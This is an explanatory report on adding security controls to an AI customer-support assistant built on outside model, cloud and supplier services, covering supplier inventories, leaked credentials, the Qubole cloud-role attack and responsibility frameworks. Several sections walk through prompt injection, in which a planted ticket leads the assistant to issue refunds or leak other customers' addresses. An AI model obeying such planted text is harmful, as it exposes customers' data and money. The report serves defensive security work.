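# Adding security controls to AI systems that depend on outside models, cloud services and suppliers

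## What an AI system built on outside services consists of

Most companies that run an AI system run only part of it themselves. Their own program sends requests over the internet to other companies, which supply the language model, storage, search and often much more. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents from the past four years to map a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund or otherwise deal with one another in AI. They attribute this pattern to specialisation. A firm that does one thing tends to do it efficiently, and the firms that buy from it come to depend on it.

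NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *security control* in its glossary as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Controls keep outsiders from reading or altering the information, and keep it available when people need it. Examples include access rules, which prevent some failures; logs, which help to detect them; and caps on payments, which limit the money lost.

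Retrofitting means adding controls to a system that people already use. It mostly takes time and money if the owner runs every part of the system. But the part that needs the control may be run by a supplier, meaning any outside company whose service the system uses. The owner then has to find a workaround, ask the supplier to add the control, or go without it.

### A support assistant with six suppliers

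In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop runs a support assistant that handles 20,000 conversations a day. The assistant answers questions, reads customer records and can issue refunds.

The lowest layer of the system is rented machines in a cloud company's data centre, which run the shop's own program. The second layer is managed services, for which a supplier runs both the machines and the software and the shop controls only the settings. These include the customer database and the index in which the assistant looks up help articles and old tickets. The third layer is the hosted model, a language model that runs on its supplier's machines. The shop's program reaches it through an API, an interface by which programs send requests.

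The application, which is the shop's own code, connects all these parts. For each message, it fetches the customer's record and search results, adds them to a set of standing instructions, sends the whole text to the model and acts on the answer. It acts through connected tools. For example, when the model's answer contains a refund request in the agreed format, the application passes the request to a payment service. At the top are the users, who are the customers typing messages and the staff who take over when the assistant can't handle a request.

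Six outside services hold this up.

| Outside service | What it does for the assistant | What the shop can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Runs the shop's program and its customer database | Its own code, operating systems on the rented machines, network and access rules |
| Hosted model | Writes the replies and the requests to tools | The text it sends, and whatever settings the supplier offers |
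| Managed search index | Finds relevant help articles and old tickets | What goes into the index and who may query it |
| Tracing service | Records each step of a conversation so that engineers can find faults | What the shop sends to it |
| Help-desk product | Gives staff a place to work on tickets; its own AI feature summarises them | User accounts, and whatever settings the supplier offers |
| Payment service | Pays refunds | Which requests the shop sends, and the permissions on its key |

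The shop bought the help-desk product to handle tickets, but the software included an AI model that the shop never chose.

### How cloud companies divide security duties

For ordinary cloud services, the standard way to divide security work between provider and customer is called shared responsibility. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* covers four cases. An organisation with its own data centre is responsible for everything. When it rents infrastructure, the cloud company is responsible for the building, the physical machines and the physical network, and the customer for operating systems, network rules, applications and data. On a rented platform, the cloud company also runs the operating system, leaving the customer with applications and data. With finished software, such as Microsoft 365, the supplier manages nearly everything. In all four cases, the customer remains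 responsible for its own data, devices, accounts and identities.

The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides security in the same way. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, and the customer handles security "in" it. The customer fully inherits some controls from AWS, such as physical security at the data centre, and does not have to carry them out itself. Other controls apply to both parties. AWS patches the infrastructure, while the customer patches the operating system and applications it runs on top, so a customer that leaves all patching to AWS leaves its own software unpatched. The customer can use documents describing AWS's controls in its own checks, but it cannot inspect the data centre in person.

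The online shop therefore has a different share of the work with each supplier. It must install security updates on its rented machines. It does not have to do this for the managed database, but it must decide who can read the tables. It controls little in the help-desk product beyond its own staff's accounts.

### What a hosted model adds

A hosted model resembles other platform services in that the customer sends a request and the supplier runs everything behind the API. It differs from a database in two ways that directly affect security controls.

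*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates components whose behaviour people write explicitly, such as scripts and configuration files, from those that get their behaviour through training. An engineer can read a refund rule in code and work out what will happen to an $80 order. Nobody, including the company that made the model, can predict its behaviour in this way by reading its weights, the numbers that training sets. Engineers therefore have to test the model, and tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a shop instructs the model never to approve a refund above $100, and the instruction fails in one conversation out of a thousand. At 20,000 conversations a day, that makes twenty failures daily, yet a test of 500 conversations would show no failures about six times in ten (0.999 to the power of 500 is roughly 0.61). This calculation assumes that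 failures occur at random, but an attacker would deliberately look for them.

The other difference is that the model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the old tickets as one stream of words. An attacker can therefore place instructions where the developer expected only data, an attack called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt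 injection will never be completely cured.

A customer of the shop could write an instruction in a ticket for the assistant to approve any refund request containing a certain word. The search index would store the ticket and might return it weeks later as a similar case, and the instruction would then reach the model alongside the shop's own. David C advises assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and limiting those tools with ordinary code. Whatever text a ticket contains, the application can then refuse any refund that exceeds a fixed sum, is for someone else's order, or goes to a card other than the one used to pay. He also passes on a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant reading a customer's message could do no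 more than the customer could do from their own account page.

For its AI services, Microsoft is responsible for the infrastructure, model hosting and the platform's built-in safeguards, while the customer is responsible for managing the risk of prompt injection. The customer is therefore responsible for a weakness in a component that only the supplier can change. Several bodies have written frameworks that divide these duties in more detail, but under all of them the model still runs on the supplier's machines.

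### One control, four difficulties

Suppose the assistant has been live for a year when the shop's security team decides that no model should receive a customer's card number. People type card numbers into support chats, so the team wants a filter that masks any string of digits that looks like one before the text goes out.

The filter is easy to add to the assistant because the shop's own code sends the text to the hosted model. The filter can sit just before that call or in a gateway, a single program through which all requests to models pass. The shop can't add the filter to the help-desk product, whose AI feature reads tickets on the supplier's machines and sends them to a model the supplier chooses, without passing through any of the shop's code. Microsoft notes that an AI supplier "might choose to expose" a control to its customers as a setting, but customers can't count on getting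 one. Without a setting, the shop can switch the AI feature off or mask the numbers before the tickets enter the help desk, which also hides them from the shop's own staff.

Even if the setting exists and an administrator turns it on, it is hard to tell whether it works. The administrator sees the ticket and the finished summary but not the text sent to the model. A summary without a card number is weak evidence, because the model may have received the number and left it out. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use a similar customer-service chatbot to illustrate the general problem: one organisation makes the model, another hosts it, a third adds instructions and filters, and each can usually see and control only the part it manages. They add that an open model does not solve this, because the software around it may stay closed. The usual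 monitoring will not help much either. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that conventional software tends to stop with an error message when a part is no longer compatible with the rest, while an AI system keeps giving plausible answers, and dashboards show normal response times and error rates.

A supplier's change can weaken a control even when the customer has changed nothing. If the help-desk company extends its AI feature to read attachments, for example, the shop's masking setting, which covers only typed text, will leave them unmasked. A change to the hosted model can affect more of the application, because so much of it is fitted to that particular model. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an operator who has tuned its prompts, test thresholds and filters to a model's behavior when the supplier silently replaces that model. The operator can restore earlier versions of all its own components,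 but not of the supplier's model. The problem is less severe where a supplier sells dated versions and keeps them available, because the customer can stay on one until the supplier retires it.

The shop needs a masking setting that covers attachments, a log of what the AI feature sends out, and notice before changes. But it signed the help-desk contract before anyone thought of these things, so it now has to ask for them as favours or wait for the renewal. Its existing clauses may also be the wrong kind. Gözüküçük-Ugurlu, in *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, argues that purchasing teams rely on updated contract language and lawyers on indemnities, while the dependence itself gets little attention. An indemnity may pay for some of the damage after card numbers leak, but it does not mask the numbers beforehand. The six suppliers also have six separate contracts, probably negotiated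 by different people in different years. The industry coalition CoSAI, in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), names such isolated contracts as a source of blind spots, since nobody oversees the handovers between them.

According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who holds influence in AI supply chains, large business customers can sway the companies that supply their models and infrastructure. The study also describes how model suppliers can lock customers in by bundling developer tools and specialised features. A shop this small is probably more likely to be locked in than to sway its suppliers.

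### The same assistant run in-house

If the shop instead ran everything on its own machines, with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), the card-number filter would be a change to its own software. Its engineers could place the filter directly in front of the model, record exactly what the model received, and keep the same weights for as long as they liked, all without a supplier's consent.

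Hardly any real AI system runs entirely in-house. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* reports that nearly all AI deployments rely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds, and a shop needs an outside payment company to refund a card payment even if it runs its own model. An operator that owns its machines still depends on software written by others. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that they pull in 11,508 further packages, with about 392 million lines of code in all. For every line the operator chooses deliberately, dependencies add nearly four more. The operator is free to change any of that code, which is a real advantage, but has read almost none of it. Running the model in-house also doesn't make its weights easier to interpret or prompt injection less effective.

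With an open-weight model, the shop would be only a few months behind in model quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the best proprietary ones at the start of December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months as of May. That lag is acceptable for a support assistant. The machines, and the staff to look after them day and night, are likely to cost the shop more.

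Suppliers' best argument is security. Microsoft contends that organisations with their own data centres usually leave some security duties undone for lack of staff and money, and that handing routine duties to a cloud company frees people for the rest. It recommends starting with finished AI products and building your own only if you have deep expertise. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells those products, but its point about undone work is plausible and has become more urgent. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public and before users received them. The same method should work against other software whose fixes appear in public, and owners who install updates late give attackers more time to use it.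 A company that runs a database for thousands of customers can patch all of them at once, and has staff on duty to do so at night. The shop should compare that with how it actually handles patching, including when the one person who knows the system is on holiday.

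## Finding every outside service, credential and data flow

The shop can't add controls to a service it doesn't know about, so the work starts with an inventory of outside services. The shop's engineers could probably name its six suppliers from memory, but a search of company records would turn up more, such as a meeting-notes app that one team tried, or a data company that the shop stopped paying two years ago and that can still read its files. For each service, the inventory lists what data the shop sends it, which credentials (keys, tokens or passwords that let a person or program in) connect it to the shop, what someone with those credentials could reach, and who at the shop is responsible for it.

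No single record lists every outside service, credential and data flow. The search below starts with documents the finance department already has and ends with those that only suppliers can provide.

### Invoices

The finance department can export a list of all payments made to software companies, including those made on company cards or claimed as expenses. The list should go back several years, since a supplier may still have access after payments stop. Purchases through a cloud company's marketplace are easy to overlook because they can appear as one line on a long cloud bill.

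Free accounts and trials leave no invoice, and neither does an AI feature that a supplier adds to a product the shop already has. For example, the help-desk bill may stay the same when the supplier switches on ticket summaries. The feature won't appear in the shop's network logs either, because it runs on the supplier's machines. Someone therefore has to check the administrator settings of every product on the list for AI features, and ask the supplier which model each one uses and what text it receives. This needs repeating a few times a year, because suppliers add features between renewals and may switch them on by default.

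### Outgoing network traffic

Before a program contacts an outside service, it normally looks up the service's name to get a network address. Logs of these lookups, together with firewall logs, show which services the shop's machines contact and roughly how much data they send. A month of logs is a sensible minimum because some jobs run only when the monthly accounts close. Engineers then match each name to an invoice. A name without an invoice might belong to a free error-tracking tool that a developer added to the code.

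Because the traffic is encrypted, logs of outgoing connections can show that the assistant sends two gigabytes a day to the tracing service, but not whether that data includes card numbers. To find out, engineers have to read the code that builds the requests or record the requests before they leave. The logs also won't include chatbot use on staff members' own phones, and they may not include a supplier that collects data by connecting to the shop's systems from outside.

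### Stored credentials

Nearly every key the shop holds gives access to an outside service, so searching for keys also helps identify suppliers. Engineers should search the code and its full history, configuration files, the build system and the cloud company's secret stores. Tools such as TruffleHog recognise keys by their format and test whether they still work.

Owners rarely cancel AWS keys after they leak. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes an August 2026 test of 10,616 AWS keys that had surfaced in public places, such as code histories and published datasets, over the previous four years. All the keys had worked when the company, which makes TruffleHog, first found them. In the test, 88% still worked, and 768 gave full control of a business's AWS account. The median working key was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it.

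The shop also needs a list of the keys it has given to suppliers. *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker got into Airbyte Cloud, a service that copies data between its customers' systems, and accessed some of the credentials that customers had stored there. The systems that issued the keys are a better place to look for them than the shop's own code, because a code search won't find a key that an employee typed into a supplier's settings page. The shop's database has a list of accounts and its payment service has a list of keys, often with the date each was last used.

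Some suppliers access the shop's cloud account through a cross-account role, which doesn't require a key from the shop. The shop can find these roles only by examining the account.

### Cloud roles that trust outside accounts

Suppose the shop once hired a company to analyse sales files stored in the shop's AWS account. Instead of handing over a permanent key, the shop could create a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026), in *Trusted by Default*, describe how such access usually works:

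1. The shop creates a role in its own AWS account and gives it permissions, such as reading the sales files.
2. The shop attaches a trust policy to the role. The policy names the outside AWS account that may use the role, and usually requires an agreed code, the External ID.
3. When the supplier needs the files, a program in its account sends AWS a request called AssumeRole, with the role's identifier and the External ID.
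4. AWS checks the account and the code, then returns temporary credentials. These carry the role's permissions and expire, by default after an hour.

The External ID protects the shop against a dishonest customer of the same supplier. The supplier may use one AWS account for all its customers, so without an External ID, another customer could enter the shop's role identifier in its own settings and have the supplier fetch the shop's files. If each customer has a different External ID, that request carries the wrong one and fails. The External ID protects much less against someone who has broken into the supplier, because the supplier has to store it to use it. Morrow and colleagues' sample policy also trusts the supplier's whole account, so an attacker needs to control only one user in it with permission to assume roles.

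### The Qubole attack of October 2026

Qubole is a cloud platform for processing large amounts of data, and its customers create roles of this kind so that it can work in their AWS accounts. On 14 October 2026 someone with credentials from Qubole's own account began assuming those roles. The first requests came through a commercial VPN, and from the next day most came from a rented server. On 18 October the attacker started using a second user from Qubole's account, which the platform also used for legitimate work, and assumed roles at several companies in quick succession. The activity lasted until 26 October. Every request that Morrow and colleagues attribute to the attacker carried an External ID and succeeded.

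Once inside, the attacker listed the storage that each role could reach and downloaded files from it, sometimes everything in a storage bucket. The attacker also read secrets from the places where AWS customers commonly keep them, and used TruffleHog to check which worked. *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer's Data Exposed* (2026), from Sentra, the data-security company that first noticed the attack, reports that about 100 passwords and keys were read in seven minutes. Finally, the attacker stole backups of production databases. The attacker changed and deleted nothing, which made the theft harder to notice. AWS's management log records when a role is used, but not which individual files are read.

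The number of victims is uncertain. Sentra reports in the same post that more than a dozen organisations were hacked and that dozens of Qubole customers were affected. *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) gives the lower figure.

In most of the environments that Morrow and colleagues observed, the attacker's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account in October. Sentra found that the roles had been idle since the spring, and that some companies had kept them long after they stopped using Qubole. Those companies had set up the roles as AWS recommends, with an External ID, but had never removed them.

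Sentra concludes that good practice is not enough, and that companies should narrow each supplier's access and monitor its behavior. Sentra sells products for this, but the advice is sound for companies that still used Qubole and so couldn't delete the role. Most of the roles in this attack were no longer needed, and deleting them would have been enough. The shop should find every role that trusts an outside account and remove the ones nobody uses.

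To find which suppliers have access to the shop's AWS accounts, an engineer lists the roles in each account, picks out trust policies that contain account numbers other than the shop's, matches those numbers to suppliers and checks when each role was last used. A role that has been idle for three months may still belong to a yearly job, so it is safer to remove the supplier's account from the trust policy first and delete the role later if nothing breaks.

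Customers also have to remove permanent keys made for the same supplier. Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) reports a separate campaign between 8 and 11 October, in which attackers used customers' AWS keys for Qubole integrations. They compromised a few environments, and investigators have not established a definite link to the larger attack. According to the article, replacing credentials does not end temporary sessions that AWS has already granted, so a customer that finds a suspicious session has to revoke it separately. Wiz, the security company where Morrow and colleagues work, advises Qubole's customers to check their logs back to 1 October.

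The same list will include roles that AWS creates for its own services. These don't give outside companies access, but they can help an attacker who already has some. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* found overly broad permissions, such as full access to storage, in the default roles for several services, including SageMaker, which companies use to build and run AI models.

### App permissions granted by staff

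An employee can give a supplier access to company data with one click. For example, when an employee presses "Allow" on a meeting-notes app's request to connect to their calendar and mail, the app receives a token that may keep working for months. Administrators of Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 can see a list of these apps, what each may read and who approved it.

Access to one inbox can expose other companies. After the security incident involving Drift, a sales-chat product, the software company Elastic found that the "Drift Email" integration might have let an intruder read one of its email accounts. A few messages in that account contained credentials that might still have worked, so Elastic warned the customers concerned.

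The office suite's list covers only apps connected to it. The help desk, the code-hosting service and the staff chat system each have their own list, which an administrator has to open separately. If an employee pastes a ticket into a public chatbot from a personal account, that use won't appear on any of these lists. The shop can find out about it only by asking staff, who are more likely to answer honestly if the shop offers an approved tool at the same time.

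### Subprocessor lists

Companies that deal with the shop's suppliers but not with the shop itself are harder to find. The main source is each supplier's list of subprocessors, the companies it uses to handle its customers' data. Under European data protection law, a supplier that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's permission to use a subprocessor. If that permission is general, the supplier has to announce changes so that the customer can object. Many software companies therefore publish a list and let customers subscribe to updates.

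The help-desk company's list of the outside companies it uses is the most likely place to find which model supplier receives the shop's tickets, and a new AI company on the list may be the first sign of a new feature. But a list often covers all of a supplier's products without showing which companies each product uses, and it may include only the companies the supplier uses directly, not their own suppliers. It may also leave out companies that handle only the supplier's own records about its customers, such as account names and website visits.

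Mixpanel, an analytics company, handled records of this kind for OpenAI, which used it to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. In November 2025 attackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SiliconANGLE dates the discovery to 8 November, while OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives 9 November. The attackers exported a dataset that may have included API users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites they had come from, and their user or organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI received a copy on 25 November and published its notice the next day. In December it added that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI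 has stopped using Mixpanel.

If the shop had been an OpenAI customer, the leaked data would have come from its engineers' visits to OpenAI's website, so checking the assistant's traffic would not have revealed the leak. An attacker could use the data to write to an engineer by name, quote the shop's organisation ID and ask for a new API key on a fake page. OpenAI warned its users about phishing for this reason. The inventory should therefore cover staff accounts at each supplier as well as the data the assistant sends.

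### Model resellers

The shop can't tell from a model's name which company receives the text it sends. Resellers offer many companies' models through one API, and every request passes through the reseller's machines. One reseller, 302.ai, sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others. In October 2026, Cybernews researchers reported finding 17.6 million of 302.ai's files, totaling 22.7 terabytes, in a storage bucket that anyone could open.

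Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers and model names. Some logs also contained dates of birth and home addresses. Several came from a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, a system much like the shop's assistant. The files went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai, and the researchers found no evidence of malicious downloads. They also did not find that the model makers had been breached, so a customer that had checked only the model maker's security would have missed the source of the leak.

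Consumer apps can have the same weakness. 404 Media reports that a researcher could read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes conversations to various companies' models. An employee using the app on a phone could have included the shop's tickets in those messages.

A reseller may also have suppliers of its own. OpenRouter forwards requests to many inference providers, companies that run models for others. It removed three of them in November 2026, after security researchers reported that some had suffered data compromises or appeared to break their own data policies. OpenRouter said it had notified customers who might be affected. But as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes, by 1 December it had not named the three, so even a customer with a record of which company handled each request couldn't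 check whether it was affected.

A small shop can't trace every layer, but it can reasonably follow personal data and credentials as far as the company that runs the model. Where a supplier won't answer, the shop can write "unknown" and raise the question again when the contract comes up for renewal.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions and makers. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for a model's name, version, licence, training data and known limitations. CycloneDX can also list outside services and the kind of data that goes to each, which is close to what the shop needs in its inventory.

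The fields are much easier to fill in for a model that the shop runs itself. The shop's engineers have the weight files and can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. With a hosted model, they never receive the files. Makers of leading hosted models generally don't publish a full list of training data, the model's size, or details of the filters and other software around it. The shop's entry would contain only a supplier, a model name and a version label, all taken on trust. These are still worth recording because, if the supplier announces a fault in one version, the shop can quickly see which of its systems use it.

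Tools can generate much of a bill of materials by scanning code. This is the only practical way to cover the shop's own software, because Cesarano and Monperrus found thousands of packages behind a typical AI system, far too many to list by hand. But a scan of the assistant's code won't find the help desk's AI feature, the meeting-notes app or a role left over from an old supplier, because none of them is in the code. The bill of materials can supply details for the inventory, but the shop still has to search for these items separately.

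### The finished inventory

The table shows what the shop might have at the end. "Reach" means what a thief could do with the credentials in that row. The shop should replace the job titles in the last column with people's names, and update the row whenever a supplier or feature changes.

| Service | Data sent | Credentials held | Reach | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Customer database, application logs | Shop holds administrator accounts | All the shop's machines and data there | Head of infrastructure |
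| Hosted model, bought from its maker | Messages, customer records, search results | Shop holds an API key; two engineers have website accounts | Spending on the shop's account, and any data stored in it | Lead engineer for the assistant |
| Managed search index | Help articles, old tickets | Shop holds a key that can read and write | Reading old tickets, or planting text for the model to read | Lead engineer for the assistant |
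| Tracing service | Full text of each conversation | Shop holds a key for sending data; engineers have logins | Every recorded conversation, through a login | Lead engineer for the assistant |
| Help-desk product | Tickets and attachments | Supplier holds a token for the shop's order system | Any customer's orders | Head of customer support |
| AI feature in the help desk | Tickets, sent on to a model supplier (name unknown, question sent) | Unknown | Unknown | Head of customer support |
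| Payment service | Order numbers, refund amounts | Shop holds a key that can issue refunds | Refunds, up to the limit on the key | Finance manager |
| Meeting-notes app | Recordings of support-team calls | Supplier holds a token that one employee approved | That employee's mail and calendar | IT administrator |
| Former data-analysis supplier | None since the contract ended | Supplier's AWS account can still assume a role | All the shop's sales files | None found; head of infrastructure to remove the role |

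## Deciding who is responsible for each control

Now that the shop has an inventory of the companies it depends on, it has to decide who does the work for each control and who is accountable for the result. Its suppliers have published views on this that conflict in places, and in May 2026 the industry coalition CoSAI proposed a common scheme.

### Five layers with one owner per component

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides an AI system into five layers. CoSAI's announcement of the framework (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors.

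| Layer | What belongs to it | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Company rules, legal duties, staff training | Which refunds the assistant may give, and to whom |
| Information | Classifying data and deciding who or what may read it | Customer records, old tickets |
| Application | The code around the model, its safeguards and its tools | The shop's own program |
| Platform | The machines and services that run the model and store data | The model's API, the managed database |
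| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The company that made the model |

The shop is responsible for the top three layers because it built the assistant and runs it. It buys the model directly from the maker, so the maker also runs the model. The cloud company manages the database.

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component. In its tables, which use two terms from project management, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For user accounts and access, for example, the cloud company is responsible because it runs the login system, and the organisation whose staff log in is accountable. The rule is meant to prevent arguments after an incident, in which the model supplier blames the customer's settings, the cloud company blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

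### How duties shift as agents gain autonomy

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. CoSAI grades agents from L0 to L5, on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. At L0 the system only supplies information, and at L1 a person starts every step. At both levels, the organisation using the system is accountable for what happens. At L2 a person approves a plan before the agent carries it out, and at L3 the agent works within set limits while a person watches. At L2 and L3, accountability moves to the application's builder, who has to make the approval step or the limits work.

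At L4 people deal only with exceptions, and at L5 they review the agent's work afterwards. At both levels, the company that supplies the agent platform (the software that coordinates planning and tool use) becomes accountable alongside the builder. The organisation still decides where the agent may act and when a person steps in. At L5, CoSAI also advises the organisation to write the platform company's accountability into the contract.

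The support assistant is closer to L4 than L3 in practice. It issues refunds within limits, which fits L3, but nobody can watch refunds across 20,000 conversations a day. The shop wrote its own agent software and has no platform company to share accountability with. It also has more testing to do, because CoSAI asks for a test of the off switch every month or after each deployment at L4, compared with a quarterly test of the human override at L2 and L3. The shop could bring refunds down to L2 by having staff approve each one, if it can afford the staff.

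AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four levels, based partly on who starts a task. Because the assistant acts only after a customer writes to it, it belongs in the third level, "supervised agency", even if no one is watching it. AWS recommends stronger monitoring and shut-off switches at higher levels, but it leaves the organisation running the agent responsible for these controls and transfers no accountability to suppliers.

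### Where the cloud companies disagree

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers (platform, application and usage) and generally gives security duties to whoever performs the task. At the platform layer, it calls for a safety system that filters harmful instructions before they reach the model, and it has built one into its own model service. The application needs a second safety system to inspect the text that goes into the prompt and the traffic to and from tools, and customers that build their own applications have to provide it. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes reducing AI risk as a shared responsibility. CoSAI wants to replace this kind of wording with the name of one responsible party.

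CoSAI noted when it published its framework that AWS had no AI responsibility model of its own, but AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts AI uses by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. The help-desk product belongs in the second of its five categories, which covers purchased software that includes AI. The assistant belongs in the third, which covers applications built on another company's model. AWS's example for that category is a customer-support chatbot. AWS warns that models have no access control over the data in a prompt, so the builder has to decide which data a user may see before adding it to the prompt.

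*Prompt injection security*, part of AWS's documentation for its hosted-model service Bedrock, states that the responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer".

Google's *Shared responsibility*, which covers its agent platform, makes customers responsible for securing their applications, managing access and monitoring for incidents, but it doesn't mention prompt injection. Curry and Beanish (2025) discuss prompt injection in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, which lists what Google does for each control and what its customers should consider adding. They write that either the model's maker or the company using it can filter hostile input. Google trains its models to resist such input, which gives customers a baseline, and sells an optional filter called Model Armor. Customers are responsible for limiting an agent's permissions.

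The three companies and CoSAI agree that customers must look after their own code, accounts and data. They disagree about who is responsible for a model's tendency to obey text that an attacker has planted. CoSAI makes the model's maker accountable for this weakness, while AWS makes the customer responsible for preventing attacks that exploit it. Microsoft and Google each do some of the work of preventing these attacks and leave the remaining risk with the customer.

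### A leak of customer records

Suppose the assistant has a tool that returns the customer record for any email address. The shop screens chat messages for suspicious instructions but doesn't screen old tickets. An attacker files a ticket about a late parcel and includes an instruction to look up a list of email addresses and put the matching names and home addresses in the reply. A few days later, the attacker asks the assistant about a late parcel. The search index returns the ticket as a similar case, the model follows the instruction and calls the tool, and the application sends the attacker other people's names and home addresses.

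*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that researchers attacked a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft responded with a patch.

CoSAI works through a leak of this kind and assigns each party its own duties. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility to prompt injection and for documenting known weaknesses. In this case, the maker was responsible for giving the shop a model trained to resist planted instructions and for telling it frankly how well that training works.

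The platform companies were responsible for protections such as keeping customers' systems separate. They appear to have done this, because the attacker reached only the shop's records, through the shop's own tool.

The shop built the application, so it was responsible for safeguards, input checks and limits on the data the assistant could reach. It did not screen the tickets and, more seriously, it let the lookup tool accept any address. The application knows which customer is signed in, so a few lines of ordinary code could have rejected every address but that customer's. Then, even if the model had followed all the attacker's instructions, it would have revealed only the attacker's own record.

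As the company deploying the assistant, the shop also had to classify its data, decide which records the assistant could read, and plan for incidents. These decisions belong to managers rather than engineers. If no manager decided that the assistant may read only the current customer's record, the engineer who wrote the lookup tool had no rule to follow.

If the same ticket had tricked the help desk's AI feature, the help-desk company would have been the builder, and the shop would have had no lookup code to correct.

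### Testing the one-owner rule

Chuvala (2026), in *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, sums up CoSAI's rule as "'Shared' is not a valid final answer." Yet CoSAI's table of responsibilities has "Shared" in 11 of the 20 cells that describe the customer's part. CoSAI uses the word there to mean that two parties have separate, complementary duties, but the table doesn't list those duties. At L4 and L5, CoSAI explicitly gives the builder and the agent platform shared accountability.

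The same problem arises with the leak. Another CoSAI table assigns each kind of text in a prompt to an owner. Under it, a customer building on a hosted platform owns the users' messages and the standing instructions, and the model's maker owns the built-in safety instructions. The attacker's instruction arrived in a document fetched by a search, and the table lists those documents as "Shared".

The rule works well for tasks that one party can carry out alone, such as writing the check in the lookup tool, but less well for results that depend on several companies, such as preventing a leak of customer records. CoSAI can assign an owner to every part of the leak only by splitting it into separate failures, and the person who has to explain the leak to customers needs all of them fixed. For independent security assessments, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for its AI Controls Matrix avoids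 this problem by requiring one from every kind of supplier.

The shop can keep the useful part of the rule by making one of its own people responsible for each result, even where a supplier does most of the work. That person can't fix the supplier's model, but can follow up with the supplier and switch off the feature if the supplier doesn't respond.

### Whether suppliers must fix prompt injection or customers must contain it

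AWS defends its position by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. It argues that a database company supplies a secure database and customers write safe code around it, and that hosted models should work the same way. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls that comparison dangerous, because a model doesn't separate commands from data as a database can. His argument undermines some of AWS's advice, such as removing special characters from input and using parameterised queries, which are the remedy for SQL injection. The planted ticket could be written in plain English with no special characters, so removing them wouldn't stop it.

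David C nevertheless makes a better case than AWS for making customers responsible for controls. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without its privileges can get it to use them on their behalf. He recommends limits on the model's tools, and the customer is in the best position to set them because the model's maker can't tell whether a particular lookup serves the person in the chat or leaks someone else's address. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

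ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the customer to a driver, who is responsible for how they use a car. The comparison fits careless use better than prompt injection, where an outsider takes control of the system.

One argument for making suppliers responsible is that only the maker of a hosted model can retrain it. Better training protects every customer, including those who never add a check to their lookup tool. The argument is stronger for finished products, because the supplier also writes the code that carries out the model's requests. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text typed into a form could make these companies' agents send customer data to an attacker. Both companies patched the flaws. Microsoft's is also listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as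 CVE-2026-21520, like other faults that suppliers are expected to repair.

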